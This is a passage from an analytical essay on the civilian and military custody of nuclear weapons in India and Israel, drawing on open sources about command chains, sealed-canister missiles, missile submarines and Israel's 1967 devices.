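The commander of the Strategic Forces Command is a three-star officer. Joseph reported in 2003 that the commander would answer, for the time being, to the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, which consists of the three service chiefs. According to the Joint Doctrine of 2017, he reported to both that committee and the National Security Adviser. The adviser chairs the Executive Council and, according to Indian Defence Review, is secretary of the Political Council. An order from the prime minister would normally reach the nuclear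 forces through the adviser.

Nobody elects the adviser, and parliament does not confirm him. Prakash points out that the first four were all former diplomats or police officers with a background in intelligence. An officer may reasonably object to taking the most serious order of his life from a civilian who has never commanded a unit.

The national security adviser is unelected, but the prime minister appoints him and can dismiss him at any time, so the arrangement is more democratic than it sounds. Menon, a former military adviser in the National Security Council Secretariat, describes "strict political control" through the adviser as the defining feature of India's nuclear strategy. He thinks this control explains why India has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and has refused to build battlefield ones. Menon is a former insider, but as a soldier he had no obvious reason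 to praise civilian control.

The adviser's secretariat prepares the material ministers use to make decisions. Saran said it houses a Strategy Programme Staff, with members from the three services, the scientific organisations and the foreign ministry. This staff judges the reliability of the weapons, gathers intelligence on other nuclear powers and plans the arsenal in ten-year cycles. Ministers therefore depend on one office for information, as Pakistan's prime minister depends on the Strategic Plans Division. But an Indian prime minister who distrusts that office can replace its head without a general's recommendation, which a Pakistani prime minister can't do.

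The adviser's position is weakest if the prime minister dies. His authority comes entirely from the prime minister who appointed him, and the published texts do not show whether he would direct the forces for a successor or lose his place in the chain of command. No statute settles the question. The government set up the National Security Council system by executive order, and Indian Defence Review called for an act of parliament to fix the lines of authority and a parliamentary committee to oversee them. Pakistan's parliament, by contrast, has passed legislation for its command body.

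### Who checks the scientists

Civilian control of the armed forces does not by itself give politicians control over the scientists. Prakash writes that India's leaders entrusted nuclear and missile technology entirely to the Department of Atomic Energy and DRDO and made critical decisions solely on their advice. The leaders deliberately provided no independent means of checking the department's plans or claims, and they excluded the armed forces from planning. An army would normally complain about a bad gun, but India's armed forces did not know what they were getting, so nobody could question exaggerated claims or hold the scientists to their deadlines.

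In 2009 K. Santhanam, a DRDO scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had exploded with much less force than the government claimed. India's atomic scientists rejected his claim. Both sides were insiders, and the armed forces, whose deterrent was in question, had no means of their own to find out who was right.

In 2013, Saran described two bodies that review India's nuclear weapons. The Strategy Programme Staff examines the quality of the weapons, and the Strategic Armament Safety Authority reviews how the organisations store and transfer them. Both are improvements on the 1990s, but the safety authority answers to the Nuclear Command Authority, and the programme staff includes people from the organisations whose work it assesses. Prakash says the few retired officers on the staff were "shadowy figures" without proper job titles.

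The critics and Menon disagree about what political control means. The political scientist Vipin Narang, whom Ramana and Borja quote, thought that technical bureaucracies and scientists drove the evolution of India's forces and that the Prime Minister's Office exercised "far too little discipline" over them. Menon's examples of strict control are mostly decisions to refuse something, such as battlefield weapons. A prime minister can refuse a weapon without knowing much about how it works, but to judge whether the weapons he has will work, he needs advice from someone other than their makers. The critics have the better case on this narrower point, and Menon partly concedes it when he writes that the scientists had the greatest influence on decisions in the first decade after the tests.

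### Civilian control against readiness

Dividing the warheads protects strongly against unauthorised use. Tellis concluded that neither the atomic scientists, nor DRDO, nor the armed forces could launch a weapon alone, because none had all the parts. A rogue general would need accomplices in two civilian organisations, and a rogue scientist would need the help of a missile crew. In Pakistan, where one military organisation stores the warheads and manages the codes, conspirators would need accomplices in fewer organisations. Menon calls India's three organisations "mere custodians" that cannot act without political approval.

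The same separation gives an enemy more ways to disarm the country. If a core, a firing assembly and a launcher each have an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of one another, the chance that all three survive is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a complete weapon kept in one place. These figures are invented, and a country with many stores could pair a surviving core with any compatible assembly. But people would still have to move and assemble the parts while the country was under nuclear attack.

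This is Prakash's main complaint. The theory that a late reply deters as well as a quick one assumes that technicians can assemble and transport the warheads safely amid turmoil, that there are enough of them, that the command system survives, and that the warheads then work. He thinks India would find these conditions hard to meet, and that it is "courting disaster" by isolating its forces in peacetime from weapons they might have to use at very short notice. Another retired admiral, Verghese Koithara, argued in a 2012 book that managing the weapons this way made India's deterrent less believable, partly because it suggested that the country's leaders weren't serious.

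Saran answered critics of this kind in his 2013 speech. He said that India had built communications to withstand a first strike, with back-ups, and regularly held drills to test its response to surprise attacks. He thought it naive to expect all this to have emerged overnight after 1998. He defended the military's exclusion by arguing that strategic decisions had to be "anchored in the architecture of democratic governance". Prakash found that argument bland, though he credited the speech with correcting many misconceptions. Prakash has a point, because ministers can keep the decision to themselves and still let officers help plan how to carry it out.

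A better argument for keeping the parts separate is that India has promised not to strike first, so it gains little from being able to fire within minutes. It needs enough weapons to survive an attack, and an attacker who is unsure of finding every store has reason to hold back. This argument holds as long as the stores stay hidden and the parts can still be brought together, but outsiders can't check either condition. The evidence that India's weapons were unready is good for the 1990s but much weaker for the years since 2003, when it consists mainly of retired officers' criticism and officials' assurances.

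The critics won some changes. By Menon's account, the Strategic Forces Command corrected the scientists' excessive influence in the late 2000s, and Prakash agreed in 2014 that it was becoming more efficient and took part in regular drills and missile tests. Both men wanted a full-time chief of defence staff. The chairmanship of the Chiefs of Staff Committee rotated among the service chiefs, who held it for between 30 days and 18 months while still running their own services. Menon doubted that a chief would hand his service to a deputy during a war to stay beside the prime minister.

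The government created the post of Chief of Defence Staff in December 2019. The chief is permanent chairman of the committee and military adviser to the Nuclear Command Authority, but does not command the three services, unlike Munir, who commands Pakistan's. The first chief, General Bipin Rawat, died in a helicopter crash in December 2021, and the government left the post vacant for more than nine months.

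Prakash expected it would be harder to write new procedures that removed the scientists from the chain of command and gave the military control of the weapons. New missiles were making this change urgent, because a scientist can't easily bring a core to a missile sealed in a tube or to a submarine at sea.

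## India's sealed missiles and missile submarines

Indian officials have never announced that the armed forces hold complete nuclear weapons in peacetime. But India is now building missiles that travel sealed inside their launch tubes and submarines that hide at sea, and neither works well if scientists keep part of the warhead elsewhere. The armed forces may therefore be gaining custody without any minister having had to defend the change in public.

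### Missiles in sealed tubes

A canister is a tube that protects a missile from the weather while it travels by truck and also serves as its launcher. According to SIPRI, a gas generator usually pushes the missile out of the tube before its engine ignites. A missile launched this way already has its warhead fitted, so the crew can fire quickly.

Technicians can fit the warhead to an older missile during a crisis. If the missile is stored in a canister, they have to fit the warhead before they seal the tube, or reopen it and lose much of the time the canister saves. A regiment that receives a sealed missile with a warhead inside has custody of a complete weapon, and the atomic scientists no longer hold a core they could refuse to release.

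Outsiders can't tell from a photograph whether a canister has a warhead inside. India could seal its missiles without warheads in peacetime and fit the warheads at a depot when war looked likely, though the canisters would then do little except protect the missiles from dust and damp.

Two Indian missiles use canisters. One of them, the Agni-V, has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach most of China. DRDO launched one from a canister in January 2015, and Kristensen and Korda date its first deployment to 2023. They estimate that India has eight launchers with up to three warheads each, because a test in March 2024 reportedly released several re-entry vehicles from one missile.

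The Agni-P has a range of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, which covers Pakistan. After its fourth flight in June 2023, the defence ministry said the test had paved the way for the armed forces to receive it. According to SIPRI, its mobile canister launcher will let India put missiles on alert faster in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda expect the Agni-P to enter service in 2027, but *Inside India's growing nuclear arsenal and deterrence strategy*, in the Financial Express, lists it among the missiles the army already fields.

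The case that India seals live warheads into these missiles in peacetime goes back to a 2018 paper by Vipin Narang. India's World's *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?*, an explainer that the magazine's staff prepared with AI assistance, summarises it. Narang noted that DRDO had described the Agni-V as launchable "from anywhere at anytime", and that its video of the 2015 test showed the canister's seal intact until launch. He concluded that India's force might no longer be de-mated. The official evidence he cited is only a slogan and a test video. Test missiles carry no live warheads, so the video shows how the weapon works but not whether the missiles in Indian garrisons are armed.

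### Why a submarine needs complete weapons

Governments put nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. A submarine on patrol could still retaliate after an attack had destroyed India's airfields, missile garrisons and warhead stores, but only if it had left harbour with the warheads in its tubes. If it went back for them, it would be sailing to a port the enemy had probably hit, and if it surfaced to meet a supply ship, it would reveal its position.

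A country can build such submarines and still keep them unarmed in port. The analyst Kunal Singh argued in a May 2026 essay, which India's World also summarises, that this would defeat much of the purpose of building three submarines. Loading the warheads during a crisis would be difficult, and an enemy might see it as preparation for an attack and strike before the submarines had dispersed. This is a good argument that India should keep the submarines armed in port if it wants them to deter anyone, but it isn't evidence that India does so.

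India has launched four nuclear-powered submarines of the Arihant class. *Arihant* and *Arighaat* have four missile tubes each. *Aridhaman*, which has eight, reportedly entered service in April 2026. Clark (2026) writes in *India commissions third ballistic missile submarine* that experts expect the next one to follow in 2027. Kristensen and Korda write that India is also developing a successor class, which could eventually bring the fleet to six to eight submarines.

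The missiles lag behind the submarines. Only *Arihant* has an operational missile, the K-15, which has a range of just 700 kilometres. The submarine can carry up to 12 of them. The K-4 has a range of about 3,500 kilometres, but *Arighaat* has fired it only twice, most recently in December 2025, and Kristensen and Korda think it needs more tests. Even with an operational K-4, a submarine would have to stay in a small part of the northern Bay of Bengal to hit Beijing, some 3,200 kilometres away. Commodore Anil Jai Singh, a retired submariner quoted in StratNews Global's *India now has a deployed nuclear deterrent at sea or does it*, said in April 2026 that with three submarines the navy could always keep one on patrol. That seems premature while two of the three have no operational missile.

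Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced *Arihant*'s first deterrence patrol in November 2018 and said it completed India's nuclear triad, the ability to deliver nuclear weapons by land, sea and air. He did not say whether the missiles had warheads. According to India's World, The Wire quoted an unnamed former admiral who said they did. In 2021, SIPRI was still unsure whether India had conducted a true deterrence patrol.

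### Twelve warheads

The 12 warheads that SIPRI listed as deployed in 2026 are all on one submarine. Kristensen and Korda count none of the Agni-V's warheads as deployed, although they cite canisters as one reason to think Indian practice is changing. *Arihant* can carry at most 12 K-15s, which suggests they based their count on the capacity of its tubes. They attach "considerable uncertainty" to the figure.

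They had better evidence for a similar estimate about China, where they could cite US Defense Department reports and private remarks by American officials that a Chinese submarine on patrol may carry warheads. For India, they cite the canisters and the patrols, and infer that a country that sends missile submarines on deterrence patrols probably arms them. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a report that someone loaded warheads.

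The other standard estimate appears in the Nuclear Notebook, a column that Kristensen, Korda and their colleagues write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) said when announcing the column's 2024 edition that India appeared to be increasing its readiness, partly by "pre-mating" some warheads.

Press accounts of the September 2026 edition are less clear. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026) reports more than 160 warheads for operational launchers but doesn't specify whether they are fitted in peacetime. A warhead "for" a launcher can be stored far from it. Outlook India's *India's Nuclear Stockpile Estimated At 190 Warheads* reports that the Federation counts none as deployed and about 178 as stored. That leaves 12 of the 190 unaccounted for, the same number SIPRI counts on the submarine, so the article may be based on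 a misread table.

The Indian air-power think tank CAPSS (2026) objected that journalists confuse high alert with the normal operation of a strategic submarine. The distinction is fair, because a submarine can carry warheads for weeks without being ready to fire them within minutes. But the idea did not come only from journalists, since Kristensen and Korda also write that India may have started occasionally keeping warheads on high alert.

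Zahir Kazmi, an arms control adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, made the opposite mistake. Within hours of the report's release, he wrote that it vindicated his long-standing claim that India had moved to peacetime mating. According to StratNews Global's report of his words, he treated SIPRI's "may have started" as fact, a reading that served his employer's interests.

India's defence ministry has not confirmed the estimate. The government recently told parliament that it was committed to "credible minimum deterrence" and no first use, according to The Tribune's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads, says US report*. An armed submarine is compatible with both commitments. The 2003 cabinet statement does not promise to keep warheads apart from missiles, so the government can abandon that practice without changing its doctrine or announcing anything.

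### Orders to a hidden submarine

A crew cut off from the people who hold the codes can't fire a weapon with a coded lock. This problem is worse at sea, because a submarine on patrol depends on radio alone. Keeping the code in a safe on board would avoid it, but then enough officers acting together could open the safe and fire without orders.

Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals, but very low frequency signals penetrate some metres below the surface, where a submerged submarine can receive them through a trailing antenna. India has a very low frequency transmitter at INS Kattabomman, a naval station in Tamil Nadu. The crew can't reply on the same system, and raising a mast to transmit risks detection. Headquarters may therefore not know whether an order has arrived, and the captain has no safe way to ask about an order that makes no sense to him. Headquarters has to send any order to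 stand down through the same system.

Little is known about how India guards against unauthorized use of its sealed missiles and submarine missiles. Kampani's informants said that the air force's bombs had no permissive action links in the 1990s, and the government has not described any locks on its submarine missiles. The two-person rule that Saran mentioned in 2013 could apply on a submarine, but both people would then normally be naval officers.

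India could put a civilian scientist on each patrol to hold one of the codes. This is a guess based on the armed forces' Joint Doctrine of 2017, which says that scientists serve in the Strategic Forces Command. No official source confirms that any of them go to sea. A scientist who did would have nobody from his own organisation aboard to call on.

Civilian scientists still work on the submarines and their weapons on shore. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre is reportedly making the reactor for the next class of submarine, and the warheads need maintenance between patrols. This work gives civilians regular access to the weapons, but once a submarine sails, they can no longer prevent a launch by withholding anything.

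### Theatre commands and the nuclear chain

India is also reconsidering who commands its forces in a war. It has 17 regional commands, each belonging to a single service. During the fighting of May 2025, the three service chiefs had to coordinate from an improvised joint centre in the army's war room, according to Republic World's *Learning From 'Op Sindoor'*. General Anil Chauhan completed a plan for three theatre commands before he stepped down as Chief of Defence Staff at the end of May 2026. The command in Jaipur would face Pakistan, the one in Lucknow would face China, and the one in Thiruvananthapuram would cover the sea. Each would have a four-star commander with operational control of all army, navy and air force units in its area, while the service chiefs would only raise, train and equip forces.

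The Strategic Forces Command does not fit neatly into this scheme, because its units come from all three services and its targets could be in any theatre. The Week's *Who will control India's nuclear weapons after military theaterisation?* found no clear answer and looked at several models. India could give the command the same status as the theatres, make it a separate service as China did with its Rocket Force in the 2015 reforms, or copy the United States, where a four-star officer heads Strategic Command. The magazine also mentioned Pakistan's new four-star Commander.

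Rank would matter because two commanders will want the same equipment. Kristensen and Korda attribute 48 warheads to Jaguar and Mirage aircraft that can also carry ordinary bombs. On the first day of a war with Pakistan, the commander in Jaipur would want those aircraft over the front, while the head of the nuclear forces would want to hold some back. The head of the nuclear forces is currently a three-star officer and would be arguing with a four-star general. At sea, the maritime commander would control the ships and aircraft that protect the missile submarines, but not the submarines themselves.

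Promoting the head of the Strategic Forces Command would solve the problem of rank without moving any warheads. A separate service would have its own recruits, budget and depots, which would give it a strong claim to hold the warheads outright, though it would still have to borrow aircraft from the air force.

Civilian control depends more on the route an order takes than on the commander's rank. At present the prime minister can reach the nuclear forces through the National Security Adviser, a civilian. If the reform put the command under the Chief of Defence Staff alone, every order would pass through a general who could delay it or issue an unauthorized one that looked genuine. Nothing published shows that the government intends such a change.

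The plan was still waiting for top-level approval on 24 October 2026, according to Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026). On 16 November Chauhan's successor, General N. S. Raja Subramani, told a conference that the commands were an operational imperative. webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026) reports that he expected India to be well on its way to creating them before the next edition of the conference. As far as is publicly known, the government had approved neither the theatre commands nor a place for the nuclear forces by 16 November.

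### Control without a separate part

If the armed forces hold complete weapons, coded locks are the closest substitute for having scientists keep the cores in a vault. But a minister can give a general the code in one telephone call, while releasing the cores takes convoys, technicians and hours in which he can change his mind.

Indian law adds little protection, since the Political Council's authority comes from a cabinet decision that a later cabinet could quickly change. An officer who fired without orders would be breaking military law, but he could be punished only after the launch.

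The power to appoint is a stronger safeguard. Over several years, an Indian government can fill the chain of command with people it trusts, although it can't replace a submarine captain who is out of contact.

The remaining safeguard is the military's habit of obeying civilians. India's lack of coups probably had little to do with scientists holding the cores, so there is no obvious reason for that record to end when they lose control of them. Obedience gives less protection against mistakes. In March 2022 India accidentally launched what appeared to be a conventional cruise missile, which landed 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, and the government made no public statement for two days. Nobody suggested that the crew was disloyal. Storing warheads separately also guards against this kind of accident, and good discipline only partly replaces that protection.

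Civilian control of the new weapons therefore probably depends mainly on appointments and habit. Codes may be a third safeguard, but outsiders can't confirm this. The government can still limit how many warheads it keeps this way. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, 128 of the 190 warheads are for aircraft and older land-based missiles, and scientists could keep holding parts of those for as long as the weapons stay in service. Another 26 are in storage, probably for additional Agni-Vs, the Agni-P and the K-4, all of which are carried in a sealed tube or a submarine.

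## Israel's civilian nuclear agency and the 1967 device

India's scientists kept the parts of the warhead they knew how to make. In Israel, the first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, deliberately chose civilian control at the start. He kept the army out of the nuclear project and told most other civilians very little about it. Nearly all the evidence comes through Avner Cohen, so his several accounts don't independently confirm one another.

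### A project outside the army

Israel's nuclear work began in the army's small Science Corps, formed during the war of 1948. One of its units, under the chemist Israel Dostrovsky, searched the Negev desert for uranium and found only small amounts in phosphate rock. Cohen recounts in *Governance and Political Control in the Israeli Nuclear System* that the army shrank after the war and gave up its research units. The defence ministry took them over.

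On 16 June 1952 Ben-Gurion signed a secret order creating the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, whose existence became public only two years later. He chose his scientific adviser, the chemist Ernst David Bergmann, as chairman. Its laboratories were a branch of the defence ministry, where Bergmann was also head of research, although the commission looked to outsiders like a committee of professors.

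While Ben-Gurion was both prime minister and defence minister, nobody had to ask which office the project belonged to. Moshe Sharett raised the question in 1954, after he had succeeded Ben-Gurion as prime minister and another man had become defence minister. Ben-Gurion replied that he had not considered in which capacity he was acting when he set up the commission. He thought it was probably as prime minister, and wanted someone to check which title he had signed under.

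Ben-Gurion returned as prime minister and defence minister in 1955 and put Shimon Peres, the director-general of the defence ministry, in charge of the project. Peres found a supplier in France, which agreed in 1957 to help build a reactor near the desert town of Dimona, with an underground plant to extract plutonium from its fuel.

The army as an institution had no say in the nuclear project. Ben-Gurion told the chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, about it, and he and Peres confided in a few generals they thought friendly, but only as individuals. Cohen gives several reasons. Ben-Gurion regarded the project as scientific and as his own, and he did not want it to compete with the army for money. He also feared opposition from senior officers who had served in the Palmach, the elite pre-independence force. Many of them thought that Peres, who had never worn a uniform, did not understand security.

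The cabinet learned little more than the army did. Ben-Gurion gave a few senior ministers from his own party a vague and partial account and never asked the government for a formal mandate. Peres later said that he had reported on Dimona only to Ben-Gurion.

The two men also kept much of the cost out of the budget that parliament voted on by secretly raising money from wealthy Jews abroad. Peres said they raised more than $40 million, half the cost of the reactor. It isn't clear what he counted, and his critics put the cost at $300 million. Because the donations bypassed the treasury, generals could not complain that Dimona had taken money from their tanks.

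Even the commission lost its part in the project. Its seven members resigned in February 1958, writing to Ben-Gurion that the commission had not met since 1956 and that officials had been acting in its name without its knowledge. Bergmann stayed on as chairman, with no other members. Peres picked Emanuel Pratt, an army engineer who left the service to take the job, to build Dimona. In 1958 the defence ministry also founded RAFAEL, a weapons development authority, which was to turn the plutonium into a weapon. Peres divided the work between Dimona and RAFAEL partly to hide its purpose. Three academic groups worked on the same theoretical problem without knowing about one another.

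### Why a democracy ran it this way

Israel had free elections and an active parliament, but Cohen (2019), in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, calls the project "a nondemocratic state within a democratic state". Decades later, Peres acknowledged that his methods had been improper and possibly illegal.

Secrecy from other governments explains part of this, since the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and the French wanted their own role hidden. Ben-Gurion also wanted to be able to deny what he was doing, and he had opponents at home in mind as well. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Avner Cohen's Interview*, from 2018, Cohen says that Peres learned his method in France, where officials were taking many small decisions about research and money that together led towards a bomb, before any government had decided to build one. A single large decision would have given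 opponents something to vote against while the project was still weak.

Ben-Gurion believed that a small state among hostile neighbours needed the power to prevent another Holocaust and could not rely on anyone else to do it. That belief explains why he wanted the bomb, but not why he kept the project from his cabinet, since the other ministers had lived through the same years. More likely, he expected an open argument to delay or stop the project.

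Cohen adds, in a chapter of the book by Born and colleagues, that surveys have repeatedly shown Israelis willing to give up their right to know about nuclear matters. That may explain why the secrecy has lasted, but it cannot justify the secrecy of the 1950s, when voters did not know there was anything to ask about.

### The 1962 conference

In the summer of 1962 Ben-Gurion finally let a small group of politicians with security experience debate the project's purpose. Most of what is known about the meeting comes from the journalist Moshe Gilboa and from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the participants.

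Peres and Dayan argued that Israel could not keep up with the Arab states in conventional arms for long. They wanted it to deter attack openly with nuclear weapons and to rebuild the army accordingly. Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, who led a smaller party in the coalition, thought this would be a disaster. They expected that if Israel openly acquired the bomb, its enemies would eventually get one too, and that Israel, with its small territory and population, would have far more to fear from a nuclear exchange than its enemies. They wanted to rely on tanks, aircraft and better technology, and to keep nuclear weapons out of the region.

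Each side relied on a prediction that later proved wrong. Peres and Dayan had doubted that Israel could keep its conventional lead, but it won the next war, in 1967, with conventional forces. Allon and Galili had thought Israel could not remain the region's only nuclear-armed state. It did so for decades, though it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria to keep its monopoly.

Ben-Gurion chose a compromise. Work at Dimona would continue without the extra money that Peres's side wanted, and the army would remain a conventional force and gain another armoured brigade. According to Gilboa, he also vetoed a nuclear test. He approved a missile project with the French firm Dassault, and the air force set up a small planning unit for it. Within about a decade, that unit grew into the base of Israel's missile squadrons. The armed forces would therefore have a means of delivering nuclear weapons, but no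 nuclear doctrine or warheads.

Allon and Galili believed they had won, but Cohen suspects that Ben-Gurion mainly wanted to calm his coalition partners. Nothing suggests that anyone at the meeting discussed who would guard a finished bomb, but the decision still affected custody. An army that trained and budgeted for nuclear war would have had a strong claim to hold the weapons. Israel's army had no nuclear mission, and the bomb became a kind of insurance policy that belonged to the prime minister.

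### A public commission and a secret agency

Levi Eshkol succeeded Ben-Gurion as prime minister and defence minister. Until then, only Peres had held the nuclear project together. Dimona and RAFAEL were far apart, and each had a strong manager who answered directly to him. When Peres left the ministry in 1965, Eshkol gave the job of coordinating them to Zvi Dinstein, whom he soon made deputy defence minister. Eshkol and Dinstein brought Dostrovsky, who had once searched the Negev for uranium, back from the United States.

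In the spring of 1966 Eshkol announced that he had reorganised the atomic energy commission. He would chair it as prime minister, and Dostrovsky would be its director-general. Eshkol also created a secret executive agency, the Minhal ("administration"), which took over Dimona, the relevant parts of RAFAEL and possibly some smaller laboratories. Dostrovsky ran that as well. In its public annual handbook, the government described the commission as advising on research and representing Israel abroad.

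Eshkol's secret founding documents made the prime minister the final authority on nuclear policy, but the Minhal was a unit of the defence ministry, which provided its budget, security and transport. This arrangement let the government list the commission's small budget openly under the prime minister's office and hide the much larger spending on weapons in the classified part of the defence budget. Dinstein supervised Dostrovsky from day to day.

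The founding documents are still classified, and Cohen writes only that people "presumed" the Minhal, not the army, would have sole custody of the nuclear assets. This was easy to presume in 1966 because Israel had no assembled device.

### One agency, two ministers

The arrangement depended on one man holding both offices. In May 1967 Egypt sent its army into the Sinai desert and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The crisis forced Eshkol to hand the defence ministry to Dayan, on 2 June in most of Cohen's accounts. Within hours Dayan dismissed Dinstein and gave his responsibilities, including the nuclear ones, to Zvi Zur, a former chief of staff.

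Dostrovsky now had both a political chief, Eshkol, and an administrative chief, Zur, who answered to Dayan. If Zur had told him to prepare a device and Eshkol had told him not to, Dostrovsky would have had to choose between the minister responsible for policy and the ministry that paid his staff and guarded his buildings.

At Eshkol's request, Galili and another former chief of staff, Yigael Yadin, hurriedly wrote a two-paragraph paper dividing authority between the prime minister and the defence minister. It barred the defence minister from using unconventional weapons without the prime minister's approval. It also listed the defence officials whom the prime minister could summon directly for information, with the defence minister's knowledge. Without that clause, Eshkol might have had to rely on Dayan for information about the nuclear project.

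The paper covered who could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, but not the executive powers that had just passed from Dinstein to Zur. A defence minister who could not order an explosion might still have been able to order preparatory steps, such as assembling or moving a device. Later governments worked for years to close this gap, beginning with a fuller agreement after Golda Meir became prime minister.

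### The devices of May 1967

By the time Dayan took over, Israel's scientists had already assembled nuclear devices. Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona on 17 and 26 May, and Israeli commanders feared that the next ones would bomb it. Egyptian memoirs suggest that Egypt planned an air attack on Israel for 27 May and cancelled it after warnings from Washington and Moscow. Dimona was probably among the targets, according to Cohen's introduction to the Wilson Center document collection *The 1967 Six-Day War* (2017).

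On the afternoon of 26 May, Eshkol told a parliamentary committee that "a certain weapon" could be crucial, and that other countries had it in the hundreds and thousands. Two days later Munya Mardor, the head of RAFAEL, wrote in his diary that he had watched teams assembling and testing a weapon system. He published the entry in 1981 without explaining what the system was. Cohen concluded from these hints and the testimony of an anonymous insider that Israel had improvised two, possibly three, explosive devices, one of which looked like a spider. The devices were untested and could not be dropped from an aircraft as bombs.

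Eshkol's remark shows that he knew about the work, but not that he ordered it. Cohen believes that the professionals went ahead to give the prime minister an option for the worst case, and that Eshkol never made a considered decision to cross the nuclear threshold. If that is right, civilian custody kept the devices away from the generals but did not ensure that the elected leader chose to have them.

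There is one small piece of evidence about who guarded the material. In late May the head of the Minhal, the civilian nuclear agency, summoned Elie Geisler, who had trained in radiation safety as a soldier at Dimona, and assigned him to guard a radioactive "package".

### Colonel Ya'akov's plan

Colonel Yitzhak Ya'akov ran weapons development for the army and was its main link to the nuclear project. He told Cohen in 1999 that he had visited the assembly hall, seen the device and decided that someone should plan how to use it. He drafted an operation called Shimshon, Hebrew for Samson. His superior, General Rehavam Ze'evi, approved it, and they took it to the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, who signed it.

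The plan was to explode a device in an empty part of eastern Sinai, as a warning, if Israel was about to be destroyed. The air force set aside two Super Frelon helicopters, its largest. One would carry the device, its equipment and the Minhal's civilians, and the other would carry Ya'akov with commandos, medics and signallers. After landing, the teams would set up radio links and run wires to a control point a kilometre or two away, where they would wait for the prime minister's approval.

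The prime minister would command Dostrovsky, who had overall charge of the operation, and the chief of staff would command the soldiers through Ya'akov. The prime minister and the chief of staff each needed their own link to the site. Each team could probably have stopped the other, since the soldiers could not explode the device without the civilians, who needed the soldiers to reach the desert and defend themselves there.

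Neither line includes the defence minister. When Ya'akov drew up the plan in late May, Eshkol was both prime minister and defence minister. Dayan took over as defence minister a few days later. He had authority over the army and, through Zur, over the Minhal's administration, but no clear role in the operation, which needed both organisations.

Cohen repeatedly asked Ya'akov who would have had custody. He wanted to know whether Rabin had the authority to sign such a plan, and whether it allowed the Minhal to hand nuclear assets over to the army. Ya'akov did not know or could not remember whether Rabin had the authority, and was vague about the handover. He dimly recalled a low-level misunderstanding over custody, but no serious dispute with Dostrovsky's people. Cohen came away with the impression that the army never had custody.

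That impression fits the seating plan, which put the device and the Minhal's staff in the same helicopter. But an air force crew would have been flying it, and once it landed, commandos would have surrounded the Minhal's staff, the only people entitled to touch the device. Dostrovsky's custody would then have depended on the soldiers respecting it. The approvals that Ya'akov described also came entirely from soldiers, which is odd for a project that Ben-Gurion had deliberately set up outside the army.

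Ya'akov insisted that his team was ready when war broke out on 5 June, but his testimony has weaknesses. He was recalling events from 32 years earlier, and he had already written a fictional version of them in which he filled gaps in his memory with guesses. He sometimes described Shimshon as a real military plan and sometimes as an amateurish improvisation.

Zur's recollection, recorded in 2001, is more restrained. He said that soon after he arrived, possibly on the first day of the war, he asked Dostrovsky and Ya'akov to examine whether a test was possible, "but not to do it". He thought the capability rudimentary and saw no political sense in demonstrating it. His account is not neutral either, because Ya'akov was then under arrest for disclosing secrets, and Zur disapproved of his talking. Both men say that people were working on a demonstration, and they differ mostly on how far the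 work had got. The physicist Yuval Ne'eman told Cohen that Dayan, when briefed on the devices, said they were "not for now, maybe for the next round".

Cohen sides mostly with Zur. He judges Shimshon "more an improvised conceptual exercise" than a plan that Israel could have carried out, and he doubts that the leadership seriously considered a nuclear explosion or was ready to conduct one. He does think the devices were real. Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's on the ground within the first few hours, and Israel won the war within six days, so the two lines of command were never tested.

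### What "introduce" meant

After the war, Israel continued towards a working arsenal without a cabinet decision to build one. Eshkol was ill and avoided raising the subject formally, and Dayan's ministry went ahead with the work.

Since the early 1960s Israeli leaders had promised that their country would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an American official, tried to find out what that meant while negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter aircraft with Rabin, who had become ambassador in Washington. Rabin explained that a weapon had not been introduced until its owner tested or announced it. Warnke answered that a country with all the components had nuclear weapons even if it had not assembled them. Decades later he told Cohen he had realised during the conversation that it was already too late to stop Israel. The sale went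 through without any nuclear concession.

Eshkol died in February 1969, and his successor, Golda Meir, met President Richard Nixon at the White House on 26 September. They talked alone and apparently signed nothing. Cohen has reconstructed their understanding from later documents and the recollections of others. Under it, Israel would not test a nuclear weapon, declare that it had one or otherwise make its capability visible, and the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States also ended the visits by American scientists to Dimona. A few months later Rabin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel would not sign the treaty, and Kissinger simply passed the message on.

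Meir and Dayan then set up a committee under Zur to decide what the promise required in practice. Dostrovsky sat on it, and Shalheveth Freier, who soon succeeded him at the Minhal, took over much of the work. They understood the promise to mean that Israel had to keep its nuclear capability unassembled. The Minhal's civilian employees would have custody of the cores, while the armed forces kept the aircraft and missiles elsewhere. Soldiers would neither guard nor maintain the cores. In a strictly literal sense, Israel would then ordinarily possess only the parts of nuclear weapons.

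Nixon does not seem to have asked for the committee's rule. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could have stored complete bombs beside its runways without breaking its promise, as long as it neither tested nor announced them. Under Warnke's, even storing the parts separately would have broken it. The rule was stricter than Rabin's definition required and too lenient to satisfy Warnke's, so diplomacy alone probably does not explain it. It also preserved an existing division, in which the Minhal had the nuclear material and the army had the machines, and this would have made it easy for both to accept.

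The evidence for the rule is weaker than the evidence for the understanding with Nixon. Cohen relies on Zur's guarded testimony and on what he calls "personal knowledge", and no Israeli government has published or confirmed the rule.

The committee also had to make it possible to join the parts quickly in a war. It oversaw the completion of a heavily guarded Minhal facility for storing and assembling the weapons, the adaptation of a few Mirage fighters to carry them, and a joint unit linking the Minhal with the armed forces. Much of this was still unfinished in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked.

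## Israel's 1973 alert and the two-minister rule

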